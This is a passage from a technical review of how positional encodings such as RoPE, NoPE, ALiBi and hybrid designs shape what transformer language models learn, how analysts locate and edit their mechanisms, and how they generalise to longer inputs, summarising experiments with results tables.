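|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.7% | 42.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 8 and 11 | 25.4% | 42.5% |
| 13 and 14 | 265 and 353 | 23.8% | 42.1% |
| 21 and 22 | 2,650 and 3,533 | 21.6% | 42.6% |
| 25 and 26 | about 8,400 and 11,200 | 26.4% | 42.7% |
| 29 and 30 | about 26,500 and 35,300 | 27.6% | 42.8% |

Stopping the rotation of planes 21 and 22 reduced retrieval scores the most. Scores fell by 6 to 15 points on the three tasks that include texts long enough to fill the model's context, and by less than 2 points on each of the other three. These planes take slightly more than the training length to complete a turn. In two similar models, one with a different base and one with a longer training length, the planes whose rotation mattered most also took somewhat more than the training length to complete a turn. The edit therefore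 shows that the model had learned to depend on rotations at that scale, but the results for neighbouring planes are too close to establish a sharp boundary from one small model.

The last row helps answer whether retrieval heads need the slow planes for their rotation or for their content match, which Bayram's deletions left open. Shi and colleagues compared deleting a plane with stopping its rotation in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, measuring how much each edit changed a head's attention. In heads that tended to retrieve information, deleting a slow plane could change attention substantially, while stopping its rotation usually changed it much less. This supports Barbero and colleagues' view that slow planes mainly match content. The measurement held everything else in the model fixed, so it shows the effect on one head's attention but not on the model's answers. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026)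 also separates weakening the fast planes' contributions from freezing their rotations in Qwen and Llama models.

Editing how a single attention head uses position can impair a model, but it doesn't always. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li removed the rotational part of the QK matrix from each head in turn in three RoPE models. In every model, the edit that most harmed the prediction of repeated sequences was to one of the two strongest previous-token heads. It raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3 8B. However, Bayram found that deleting 16 dimensions from any single retrieval head in OLMo-2 did not reduce recall, which fell only when many heads lost their slow dimensions together. A null result from editing one head may therefore mean that other heads do the same job.

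### Editing position in the residual stream

Changing rotations may not be enough to edit a token's position if the language model has also computed position on its own. *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang et al., 2024) examined this in Mistral 7B, which uses RoPE. The model had to look up a key in a list of 50 key-value pairs, and it did worst when the correct pair was in the middle. Giving that pair the position indices of the last pair raised accuracy somewhat, but not to the level for pairs at the beginning or end. Giving the correct pair the indices of the first pair lowered accuracy when it was originally near the end.

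Yu and colleagues got better results by cropping the causal mask in early layers so that the right pair's tokens could attend only to one another and to the first token of the prompt. Attention to the pair then rose in later layers, where neither the mask nor the indices had changed, so the improvement must have come through the residual stream. This suggests that a position signal derived from the mask contributes to the model's bias. But cropping the mask also keeps the pair's tokens from taking in content from earlier pairs, which could make the pair easier to find for reasons unrelated to position.

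For their next, more specific edit, they used 2,000 random strings to find individual coordinates of the residual stream whose average value rose or fell steadily with position. One was coordinate 213 in Mistral. Subtracting 0.3 from it for one pair's tokens in six middle layers made that pair receive more attention than the first pair, whether or not it was the right one.

Yu and colleagues then turned this into a general method, which multiplies one such coordinate by a factor below 1, chosen for each model. A factor of 0 deletes the coordinate, and a negative factor reverses its sign. They tested seven RoPE models and one ALiBi model, MPT-30B. On a longer list of 140 pairs, average accuracy rose in six of the eight models, including from 82.3 to 97.5 per cent in Gemma 7B and from 50.7 to 65.9 per cent in MPT. It did not change in Mistral and fell from 71.0 to 53.9 per cent in Llama 2 13B.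 They chose each coordinate partly by its performance on 100 examples of the same task, so some of the gain may come from that selection.

The edit had small side effects in the reported tests. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 60.31 before the edit and 60.38 after it. Scaling the coordinate everywhere had made the models unstable, so the final version changes only the attention from the last token in the middle layers. A badly chosen coordinate or too large a scaling factor still causes a significant loss of performance.

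Dong and colleagues edited the whole position part of the residual stream instead of one coordinate. They worked with a NoPE model trained on 2,048-token texts. After the fourth layer, they subtracted each token's average position vector $p_t$ and added a replacement:

$$\hat{h}_t = h_t - p_t + \alpha\,\hat{p}_t.$$

The replacement vectors $\hat{p}_t$ stretch the learned sequence of vectors over a longer text, and $\alpha$ adjusts their strength. The first four tokens keep their original vectors. Stretching the sequence to twice its length lowered perplexity on 4,096-token book passages from over 1,000 to 15.6, but raised it on 2,048-token passages from 11.9 to 13.5. The result shows that an analyst can change how a NoPE model represents position in a predictable direction by editing a signal that the model computed itself.

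Dong and colleagues tested this replacement only on NoPE models. They analysed an ALiBi model without editing its position vectors, and in RoPE models they removed position vectors. Removing the position part of the first four tokens' values in Llama 3 8B raised perplexity from 6.7 to 17.2, but removing the text-dependent part raised it to 17.6. In Yi 9B, another RoPE model, perplexity was 37.9 after removing the position part and 42.3 after removing the text-dependent part. Since both removals did similar damage, the damage from removing the position part is not good evidence that these models depended on position in particular.

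## How the encoding changes the mechanisms a model learns

Positional encoding influences what a model learns in training, so two models with different encodings can reach the same answer in different ways. Comparing how easily an analyst can find or edit a mechanism in each model assumes that both have the mechanism, and they may not. Much of the evidence comes from a simple task in which a model reads a list of pairs and answers a question about one of them.

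### Three ways to find an item in a list

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) identified three mechanisms that language models use to answer questions like "Which box is the pen in?" when the prompt lists which object is in which box.

- The positional mechanism works out the pen's place in the list, such as second, and retrieves the box in that place.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the box whose vector records "pen".
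- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer token. Attention heads copy this pointer from the answer to its partner in the pair, and from there to the end of the question.

A model needs the third mechanism because of the causal mask. In "the pen is in box A", "A" comes after "pen", so the vector for "A" can record "pen" but not the reverse. If the question is what box A contains, the lexical mechanism therefore has nothing to match.

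All three mechanisms normally give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for activation patching, such as these:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | bottle in C | pen in A | ball in Q | rock in N | Where is the rock? |
| Altered | bottle in Q | ball in A | pen in C | rock in N | Where is the pen? |

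They run the model on the altered prompt and save the residual stream at the last token, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. Then they patch that vector into the same point in a run on the original prompt. The vector can carry three signals: "third place", "pen" and a pointer to C. With the original list, the third place gives the answer Q, "pen" gives A, and the pointer gives C. If the model still answers N, the patch had no effect.

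If the model answers C, the patch could have transferred either a pointer or the finished answer, because C is also the correct answer to the altered prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with altered prompts whose answers did not appear in the original prompt. When they patched at the chosen layer, the model did not give the altered prompt's answer, as expected if the patch contained a pointer with no target. When they patched one layer later, the model gave that answer.

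They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on lists of up to 20 pairs. The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle it became imprecise, often leading to a neighbouring pair, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. A simple formula describes the mixture. If the three signals point to pairs $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for pair $i$ is

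$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R],$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, while the other two terms are single spikes with weights that also vary by place. For one Gemma model, this formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional account that always chose the exact place scored 0.44, slightly worse than assigning every pair the same probability.

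Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the mixture is a universal strategy, but all nine of their models use RoPE in every layer.

### Retrieval in RoPE models and hybrids

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied the same test to 22 models from eight families. Thirteen use RoPE uniformly and nine are hybrids, which here include any model that varies its encoding between layers. Each model answered 29 kinds of question, with 1,000 prompt pairs per kind. The positional ratio is the number of answers that followed the positional mechanism divided by the number that followed either of the other two. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all answers.

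| Model | Encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | RoPE | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.85 |
| Gemma 2 27B | RoPE | 33.0 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RoPE | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | RoPE and NoPE layers | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 3B | RoPE and NoPE layers | 18.6 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | RoPE with two bases | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 0.34 |
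| Gemma 4 2B | RoPE and p-RoPE layers | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 0.28 |

The ratio was at least 0.59 in every RoPE model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in every RoPE model but in none of the hybrids. The two groups separate only when all tasks are combined, not on each task.

The gap between the groups is small compared with the differences within a model family. For example, Llama 3.1's ratio is 0.59 with 8 billion parameters and 1.05 with 70 billion. Models in a family also share much of their design and training, and seven of the nine hybrids are Gemma models, so the 22 models provide far fewer than 22 independent tests.

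The comparison also can't show which design change matters. Gemma 3 still uses RoPE in every layer, but its 27-billion-parameter model has a ratio about a third that of its Gemma 2 counterpart. The two generations differ in their RoPE bases, the reach and number of their local layers, and their training. Command R7B and SmolLM3, the only hybrids that omit RoPE from some layers, have the ratios closest to those of the RoPE group. A large base doesn't explain the shift either, since Qwen2.5 uses a base of 1,000,000 throughout and includes the most positional model.

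Enouen and Galhotra also tested three models that combine attention with recurrent layers, and their ratios were between 0.59 and 0.72. One of them, Granite 4.0-H 1B, had a ratio of 0.60 even though its attention layers have no explicit positional encoding. In Granite and RecurrentGemma, nearly half the answers fitted none of the three mechanisms.

### Removing RoPE from the global layers

A more controlled test uses three models from *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), all trained with the same settings. Each has 665 million parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The first uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second alternates full-attention (global) layers with sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The third has the same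 windows but no RoPE in its global layers.

Enouen and Galhotra ran 10,000 prompt pairs from the boxes task on each model. They also trained probes to predict a pair's place in the list (1 to 20) from the vector for its box letter.

| Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Ratio | Accuracy of place probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE everywhere | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% |
| Windows, RoPE everywhere | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% | 0.40 | 91.6% |
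| Windows, NoPE in global layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 0.14 | 82.7% |

Adding windows alone did not lower the ratio, but adding windows and removing RoPE from the global layers reduced it to less than half of the original model's. The pattern was similar after another 5 billion tokens of training on longer texts, with ratios of 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13. This is better evidence than the survey of 22 models that the encoding causes a shift, but it comes from one small model per design and one task. These ratios are not comparable with those in the survey, because the boxes task favours the lexical mechanism so strongly that even the plain RoPE model has a lower ratio here than eight of the survey's nine hybrids.

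The probes test a possible reason for the shift. The positional mechanism needs an ordering ID, a signal at each answer token that gives the token's place in the list. The model works out which place the question refers to, then looks for the answer with the matching ID. Probes for the object paired with each box stayed about 99 per cent accurate in all three models, so the hybrid lost information about order but not about content. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that ordering IDs are harder to form when the layers with an explicit encoding can attend only to nearby tokens and the layers that can attend to the whole text have no encoding.

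This explanation is plausible, but the probes do not establish it. All the pairs have the same form and follow one another from the start of the list, so a probe could pick up token position instead of an ordering ID. The hybrid's 82.7 per cent is also far above the 5 per cent expected by chance, so the model still has much of the information. If each pair took seven tokens, 20 pairs would take only about 140, so two or three stacked local layers could cover the whole list. Training models with different window sizes would help test the explanation, because smaller windows should strengthen the shift if Enouen and Galhotra are right.

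### What the global layers know about position

A global NoPE layer in a hybrid can still get position information from the local layers below it. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how. Suppose a local layer averages evenly over the latest $w$ tokens, and their value vectors are unrelated and equally long. The outputs at two positions $d$ tokens apart then have a cosine similarity of

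$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{w}\right),$$

because that is the share of tokens their windows have in common. With a window of 128, outputs 64 tokens apart have a similarity of 0.5 anywhere in the text. In a model that uses NoPE and full attention throughout, the even head described earlier would give positions 1,000 and 1,064 a similarity of 0.97, so the signal fades as the text gets longer.

A global head can use this similarity to favour nearby tokens. In hybrids with up to 350 million parameters, Dawes and colleagues found that the global heads' scores hardly varied with distance before training, but the heads came to favour recent tokens early in training. Narrower windows gave a stronger signal in the residual stream and lower prediction loss. When the local layers also lacked RoPE, models with wide windows did not develop a stable preference for recent tokens and performed much worse.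 These results fit the explanation, but Dawes and colleagues did not remove the signal to test whether the heads depend on it.

A signal of this kind gives a head a token's rough distance, but not which pair in a list the token belongs to. This may be why the hybrid in the boxes experiment relied less on list position. Dawes and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which probes could read absolute position from models that used NoPE throughout, but not from hybrids.

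Hybrids can make long-range retrieval easier to locate, because it mostly takes place in the global layers. Qiao and colleagues restricted either the global or the local layers of trained hybrids to about 2,000 tokens. Predictions that depended on distant text became much worse when they restricted the global layers but hardly changed when they restricted the local ones. Probes for a fact hidden earlier in the text also improved almost entirely at global layers. In Gemma 4 2B, where every fifth layer is global, Enouen and Galhotra found that patching first had an effect at one global layer and that lexical retrieval rose sharply at the next.

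The local layers still affect what the global ones learn. Qiao and colleagues found that retrieval heads formed later in a model with 2,048-token windows than in models with smaller ones. A wide window already contains most of the text needed to predict the next token, so predictions improve less when the global layers learn to search further back. An analyst who compares two partly trained hybrids could mistake this delay for a lasting difference between their designs.

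Heads in the same layer can also learn different roles when they use different encodings. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained small models in which half the heads of each layer used RoPE and half used NoPE. When a prompt contained a hidden fact, the NoPE heads were more likely to include it among the 64 tokens they attended to most, but they also spread their attention more widely. The RoPE heads attended more narrowly, mostly to nearby tokens and the start of the text. Yet adding random noise to the RoPE heads damaged long-text performance more than adding the same noise to the NoPE heads, so the heads that attend to the right passage are not necessarily the ones whose disruption does the most harm.

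The division also changed with the share of NoPE heads. As Liu and colleagues increased that share, more NoPE heads had broad attention that missed the fact, and the remaining RoPE heads became more narrowly focused. A description of what NoPE heads do in one hybrid may therefore not hold in a hybrid with a different share.

### What the shift does to retrieval

The mechanism a model uses may affect which errors it makes. Enouen and Galhotra tested the three 665-million-parameter models on long texts containing hidden facts. In some tasks, the models had to retrieve several facts at once. In another, the text contained four hidden keys, each made of four words and paired with a number, and the models had to give the number paired with one of them. The table shows the percentage scores for the models trained on 16,000-token texts.

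| Task | RoPE everywhere | Windows, RoPE everywhere | Windows, NoPE in global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return several values for one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return the values for several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Choose one of four keys with no words in common | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| The same, with two words in common | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| The same, with three words in common | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

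The hybrid with NoPE layers was much better at returning several facts but worse at telling similar keys apart. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to the hybrid's greater use of content, since similar keys have similar content.

The model with windows and RoPE throughout complicates this explanation because its positional ratio was no lower than the plain RoPE model's, yet it also did worse at choosing between keys. However, confusion between keys increased most when RoPE was removed from the global layers. Among the models trained further on 32,000-token texts, when keys shared two words, the plain RoPE model gave a competing key's number in about 15 per cent of all answers. Adding windows raised this to 22 per cent, and removing RoPE from the global layers raised it to 44 per cent. Many of the window model's other errors were meaningless repetition.

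It is less clear that the change in mechanism caused the confusion. The positional mechanism also has to match the queried key with its earlier copy to find the key's position, so similar keys could cause errors there too. The NoPE hybrid also made some of its largest gains on a standard test that requires choosing one key among many. Patching the models as they process the confusable keys would show whether the wrong answers come from lexical retrieval.

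### Positional work in a single head

An encoding can also affect how many heads share a task. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides encodings into additive ones, such as learned vectors, T5's biases and ALiBi, and multiplicative ones, such as RoPE. The paper models RoPE's effect as one positional factor for each distance, shared by all tokens, but a score that sums contributions from several rotation planes generally has no such shared factor.

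The researchers expected RoPE to do best on tasks that combine position with content. To test this, they trained six-layer models with 16 heads per layer on random sequences. In one task, the model had to find two "trigger" words and report the distance between them. In the other, it had to count trigger words regardless of their position.

The RoPE model learned the distance task fastest and reached 93 per cent accuracy. Models with learned or fixed vectors at the input came second, ALiBi did poorly, and T5's biases and NoPE failed, with NoPE reaching 3.5 per cent. Gu and colleagues then ablated one head at a time. In the RoPE model, removing a single first-layer head cut accuracy by about 60 per cent, while removing any other head had little effect. They call this the single-head deposit pattern. It also appeared in an eight-layer model, but not when a RoPE model learned to count.

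The contrast with NoPE, ALiBi and T5's biases is weaker than it looks, because the models using them could not do the task. They had little accuracy to lose, so ablating their heads reveals almost nothing about which heads process position. A fairer comparison is with multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's design, which rotates only part of each query and key. A model with this design reached 88 per cent on the distance task and did not depend on any single head. However, the design also compresses queries and keys, so the encoding was not the only difference.

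Gu and colleagues also offer a proof that RoPE's multiplicative form produces the pattern. They show that the training signal for a distance can accumulate in a RoPE head, and that one head's small lead then grows through the layers. For ALiBi, they construct a set of examples whose training signals cancel out, but this does not show that the signals would cancel in ordinary training.

An analyst who ablates heads one by one can easily find a single decisive head, whereas a task shared among many heads can survive each of those ablations, as Bayram found with retrieval heads in OLMo-2. But finding the head does not explain the rule it follows, and removing it may affect other tasks that depend on it. Gu and colleagues describe the concentration of the task in one head as a side effect of training, and deny that the head is a reusable module for measuring distance. When they asked models to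 add up several distances, the RoPE models did well in training but failed on longer inputs.

The concentration may also arise because the task requires measuring only one distance. Applying RoPE to only one or two heads per layer gave nearly the same accuracy as applying it to all 16, so one rotary head was enough to measure it. Processing ordinary text requires measuring many distances at once, and large RoPE models have several previous-token heads as well as heads for other offsets. Li's edits to individual previous-token heads show that one of them can matter a great deal in such a model, but not that the model relies on it for nearly all its positional information.

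Adding position vectors to the RoPE model's input spread the work over more first-layer heads, but a dominant head appeared in a later layer instead. In a model that used only position vectors, removing them from the residual stream hurt accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same length. With RoPE added, this difference disappeared after the second layer. An analyst who found clear position vectors at the input of a model with both encodings could therefore overestimate their importance.

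### Whether a circuit carries over to another family

The three retrieval mechanisms appear in both RoPE models and hybrids, so it is reasonable to hypothesize that a mechanism found in one family also exists in another. It is much less likely to be equally important in both. The positional mechanism accounted for 46 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5 72B but 17 per cent in Gemma 4 2B. Removing the ordering IDs would probably do more damage in Qwen than in Gemma, even if both models form them in the same way.

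Mechanisms found in models with learned position vectors may also not carry over to models with other encodings. GPT-2 small's name circuit relies mainly on its position signal, but a hybrid could complete the same sentences while relying more on the names themselves. Pointer arithmetic depends on position vectors that heads can copy, and RoPE does not supply them. Even models with the same encoding may use different mechanisms, because training data and model size also have an effect, as the difference between the two Llama models suggests.

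An analyst can check the new model with fairly little effort by finding the layer where it retrieves its answers, running the paired prompts, and comparing how often each mechanism determines the result. Answers that fit no known mechanism also matter. They were nearly half the total in Granite and RecurrentGemma, so an analyst who looked only for the three known mechanisms could miss much of how those models retrieve information.

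## Length generalisation and whether it goes with interpretability

A mechanism found in short texts may not work the same way in longer ones. For example, a previous-token head may attend to the previous token in a text of 1,000 tokens but not in one of 10,000, so a description based on the shorter text would be wrong for the longer one. Length generalisation, the ability to perform well on inputs longer than those seen in training, depends partly on the positional encoding. If the mechanisms that generalise best were also the easiest to describe, choosing an encoding for long texts would also make the model more interpretable.

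### Three abilities with one name

Researchers use "length generalisation" for at least three abilities:

- Steady perplexity: the model predicts text beyond its training length about as well as text within it.
- Longer instances of a task: a model trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits can also add numbers of 40 digits.
- Use of distant information: the model can find and use a fact from far back in a long text.

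A model can have low perplexity on long texts without being able to retrieve information from far back. The next word often depends mainly on nearby text, so a model that ignores everything beyond the last few hundred tokens may still predict it well. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a RoPE model with an unsuitable base kept its perplexity low but could no longer retrieve distant information.

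The paper attributes the loss to a decline in how much more attention a head gives to a similar token than to a random one. In a simple case, the query has independent random components and the similar token's key is a noisy copy of the query. The similar token's average advantage at distance $\Delta$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_r \cos(\Delta\,\theta_r).$$

This sum is greatest at distance zero and can fall below zero at long distances, where the head would attend more to the random token. A larger base keeps the sum positive up to longer distances, so each context length requires a minimum base.

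### The rankings of 2021 and 2023

Press and colleagues evaluated ALiBi by perplexity. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,024-token texts, performed as well on 2,048-token texts as a sinusoidal model trained at that longer length.

Kazemnejad and colleagues argued that perplexity is a poor guide to performance on tasks, and instead tested whether models could solve larger problems than those they were trained on. They trained models with about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and turning commands into actions. In the tasks they generated themselves, they trained the models on problems of sizes up to 20 and tested them on sizes up to 40. Most models were nearly perfect on the sizes they had seen, so the encodings differed mainly on the larger ones.

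The table gives each encoding's mean reciprocal rank over the ten tasks. An encoding gets 1 for coming first on a task, 1/2 for second and so on down to 1/5 for last.

| Encoding | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| NoPE | 0.69 |
| T5's learned biases | 0.55 |
| ALiBi | 0.50 |
| RoPE | 0.33 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 0.22 |

The sinusoidal score is close to the minimum of 0.20. These scores only rank the encodings and don't measure the gaps between them. Learned vectors are missing because they have no values for positions beyond the training length. In the same models, NoPE and T5 heads attended to both near and distant tokens, ALiBi heads attended mostly to recent ones, and RoPE and sinusoidal heads favoured no particular distance.

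The ranking of encodings also depends on how a model numbers its tokens during training. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, replaced the usual positions 1, 2, 3, ... with random numbers between 0 and 1,000, sorted in increasing order. At test time they spread the positions evenly over the same range, so even longer inputs had no position values outside it. On a copying task, a model trained this way with sinusoidal encoding, which ranked last in 2023, was still about 80 per cent accurate at twice the training length. A model with NoPE, which ranked first in 2023, was only about 20 per cent accurate at one and a half times the training length.

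The benefit in ordinary language was smaller. In models the size of GPT-2 small, random numbering raised average accuracy on questions longer than the training window from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent.

### What happens to a learned rule on longer inputs

Many settings of a model's weights can solve a task on short inputs, and some fail on longer ones. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) studied which of these solutions training produces. They trained a one-layer, one-head model to output the token a fixed number of places before the last in a random sequence. Training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and test sequences had up to 48.

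With RoPE and a target one place back, accuracy fell only from 1.00 to 0.83 at 48 tokens. With learned vectors, it dropped to about 0.07, close to the 0.05 expected from guessing, as soon as the input exceeded the training length.

Because RoPE encodes only offsets, the scores that a head learned at short distances stay the same in longer texts. In every run and at every length, the RoPE head's attention peaked at the correct offset. If the longest training input has 16 tokens, a learned vector for position 30 is never used in training. It keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights. On longer inputs, the head trained with learned vectors still attended to some position within the original range. Stretching the table of vectors or reusing its last row left accuracy at chance.

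The RoPE head's accuracy fell because longer texts contain more competing tokens. If the target scores higher than the others by a fixed amount, its share of attention in a text of $L$ tokens is

$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average attention to another token relative to the target. Singh and colleagues fitted a slightly more flexible version of this formula. For a target one place back, the fitted curve gives the target 87 per cent of the attention at 16 tokens and 54 per cent at 48. If the curve continued to 1,000 tokens, the share would be about 4 per cent. An analyst could therefore have the right rule for a head and still overestimate how much the head contributes in a long text.

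Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, worked out which positional rules a single head can extend to longer texts. Suppose the score is a function $\kappa(i-j)$ of distance alone, with a single maximum at distance $c$. Once the text is longer than $c$, the head always selects the token $c$ places back, so it can extend a rule such as "look back five tokens" to any length.

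This kind of head fails at copying a list because the required distance grows with the list. A model has to look back about 20 tokens to copy 20 words, and about 40 to copy 40. This helps explain why RoPE did well in Singh's experiment but poorly in Kazemnejad's, which included copying. Han and colleagues say that addition and sorting depend on content and are outside their theory, so the theory does not explain all of the earlier ranking.

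They tested the theory by training small models on inputs of up to 20 tokens. The table shows some of the models' accuracies on 60-token inputs.

| Encoding and target | One layer, one head | Two layers, four heads each |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE, previous token | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| RoPE, five tokens back | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| RoPE, copying | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Learned vectors, first token | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learned vectors, previous token | 0.08 | 0.08 |
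| ALiBi, previous token | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| NoPE, first token | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Learned vectors did extend a rule about a fixed position, because the first token's vector is the same at every length. (For positions beyond the training length, these models reused the last trained vector.)

Before training any model, Han and colleagues also calculated how often a kernel fitted on short inputs would select the right token on longer ones. In the single-head models, this rate was 1 for all six combinations of encoding and task that generalised, and at most 0.36 for the 29 that did not. The calculation predicted generalisation no better than a rule of thumb that matches relative encodings to fixed offsets and absolute encodings to fixed positions, but it shows why the rule works.

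The ALiBi and NoPE results in the last column show where the theory stops applying. With more heads and layers, both models solved tasks that a single head could not solve using position alone. Singh and colleagues found that one ALiBi head could select the previous token with an accuracy of about 0.97, although it failed when the target was two places back. Han's single-head model selected the previous token with an accuracy of only 0.18. A different slope could explain the gap, because the standard rule gives a model with one head a slope of only 1/256.

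### No encoding wins on every task

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared nine encodings in three model sizes, with five runs of each combination. They trained the models on problems of sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. A model counted as a success if it scored at least 90 per cent at every problem size, after a correction for guessing.

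Which encodings generalised depended on the task. Sinusoidal vectors generalised when the model had to report the symbol at a stated position among the first 20. Relative encodings generalised on a basic induction task. Only NoPE succeeded at tracking brackets nested to any depth.

These results fit what each task requires. Sinusoidal encoding gives each position its own vector, and induction has to find the token just after a match. To track one kind of bracket, a model only has to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, which a head can do by averaging over all earlier tokens. But the bracket result came from one run out of five in one NoPE configuration, so it shows that such a model can learn the task, not that it usually does.

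Longer inputs usually bring both new positions and new distances between related tokens. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two by keeping the context at 256 tokens. They trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them at delays of up to 120. All three encodings they compared did well at the trained delays. At other delays, NoPE did best, followed by ALiBi and then RoPE.

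The RoPE model had already processed 256-token inputs in training, so the test involved no new rotation angles. Unseen angles therefore cannot be the whole reason that RoPE models fail on longer inputs. Perhaps the RoPE model learned the particular delays it was trained on, while the NoPE model learned to find the marker that shows where the source text ends. Nevermann and Gros didn't examine the heads, so this remains a guess. They also reported the best of five runs, and smaller NoPE models had trouble learning the task even at the trained delays.

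### RoPE over very long distances

Du, Harris and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues cite, state their main result in the title of a 2026 paper, *RoPE distinguishes neither positions nor tokens in long contexts, provably*. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* also analyses two ways a single RoPE head fails on long texts.

The difficulty comes from the trade-off between slow planes, which keep content matches stable, and fast ones, which separate neighbours. With the original base, moving one token changes the contribution of the slowest plane in a 64-dimensional head by at most about 0.013 per cent of its maximum. The fastest plane completes about 16,000 turns in 100,000 tokens, so many distant positions have almost the same angle in that plane. A larger base keeps matches stable for longer but makes neighbouring positions harder to distinguish in the planes it slows.

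A model with many heads and layers may overcome the limits of one head. Another option is to remove the rotations after training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues that an explicit encoding helps a model learn but later prevents it from handling longer texts. Its method, DroPE, deletes all positional encodings from a trained model, then briefly trains the model further at the original length. The paper reports that the converted models recover their earlier abilities and handle much longer texts than the best RoPE extensions, without training at those lengths.

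Removing the encoding does not always have this effect. Dong and colleagues also converted an existing model to NoPE, but theirs failed on texts twice its training length until they edited its position signal. The two results suggest that the details of the conversion matter.

### Positional and symbolic heads on longer inputs

The kind of head a task requires may matter as much as the encoding. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer RoPE models with one head per layer on two tasks with the same structure. In the number task, the last token is the number of places to look back. If the model finds another number there, it jumps again, and it continues until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair of symbols, and the second letter of one pair is the first letter of the next pair to visit. Both tasks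 require up to four jumps.

Accuracy peaked only after the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number task needed both kinds. Positional heads made the jumps, and symbolic heads carried the answer through the remaining layers. The letter task needed only symbolic heads.

The training inputs had about 16 tokens. On longer inputs, the letter model stayed above 90 per cent accuracy up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely generalised. The researchers lengthened the inputs by adding irrelevant tokens before the part that contained the answer, so the model never had to look further back than in training. The test therefore measured how well a head ignored extra tokens, not how well it used distant information.

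Urrutia and colleagues explain the difference with a head that has a single rotation plane. In the number task, the head's keys all start out pointing the same way, and rotation spreads them around a circle. With $n$ keys on the circle, at least two must be within an angle of $2\pi/n$ of each other, so the gap between the best score and the next best is at most about $2\pi^2/n^2$. In the letter task, the vectors for different letters stay a fixed angle $\omega$ apart and rotation shifts them only slightly, so the limit on the gap is $1-\cos(\omega - n\theta)$.

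The table gives both limits for vectors of length 1, eight letters, and rotation speeds taken from the trained models.

| Input length | Limit on the gap, number task | Limit on the gap, letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.077 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.204 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.130 |

Without rotation, the limit for the letter task would stay at 0.293 for every length. This supports the view that content matching works best in planes that turn slowly or not at all. But the letter limit in this example reaches zero at about 290 tokens, while the trained model still worked at 850, so a single plane with the average speed doesn't fully describe what the model learned.

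The poor result for positional heads also seems to conflict with Singh's finding that a RoPE head can keep the right offset on longer inputs. Singh's head had to learn only one offset and had 32 planes to distinguish it from others. The number task requires a different offset for each number, and the theoretical head has only one plane. Singh's test inputs were also only three times the training length. Together, the experiments suggest that a positional head can extend one fixed offset fairly well, but has more trouble when the offset changes with the input.

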